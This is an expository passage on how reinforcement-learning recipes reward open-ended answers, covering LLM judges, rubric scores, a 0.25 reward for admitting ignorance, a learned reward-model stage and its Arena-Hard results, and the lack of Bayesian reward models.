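### Rewards for open-ended answers

About a fifth of the prompts used in reinforcement learning for the Olmo 3 Think models were general chat, where a program can't check whether a response is helpful. Qwen3 32B judged these responses instead, scoring each from 0 to 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a blog post about Kimi K2, describes combining verifiable rewards with the model's own critique of its answers.

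The K2-Horizon team used judges with explicit criteria. For many instruction-following prompts, the reward was the share of criteria on which the judge gave the intended verdict. On factual questions with a known answer, a correct response earned 1, a wrong one 0, and an admission of ignorance 0.25. A policy that maximises this reward should answer such a question only if it has more than a 25% chance of being right. The developers chose that threshold themselves, whereas in RLHF a reward model would have learned the trade-off from people's comparisons.

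Learned reward models were still in use in 2026. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a stage of reinforcement learning on the scores of a Skywork reward model, starting from a checkpoint already trained as a search agent. On Arena-Hard v2, which tests open-ended responses, the score rose from 83.1 to 89.1 for difficult prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 for creative writing. A language model judges Arena-Hard, so some of the gain may come from preferences that the judge and the reward model share. Mathematics and instruction-following scores changed by at most 1.3 points, so the stage did little harm to those existing skills.

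### No documented use of Bayesian methods

None of these recipes describes a Bayesian reward model or uses a posterior to choose which comparisons to label. One likely reason is that developers now pay for fewer human comparisons. Delta learning, for example, labels responses according to which model wrote them, so active selection would not reduce labelling costs. Uncertainty remains a problem for the judges and reward models that score open-ended answers, since one cannot tell from a single score of 0.7 whether the judge would give the same score again or whether people would agree with it. Developers of closed models may estimate that uncertainty without publishing their methods.
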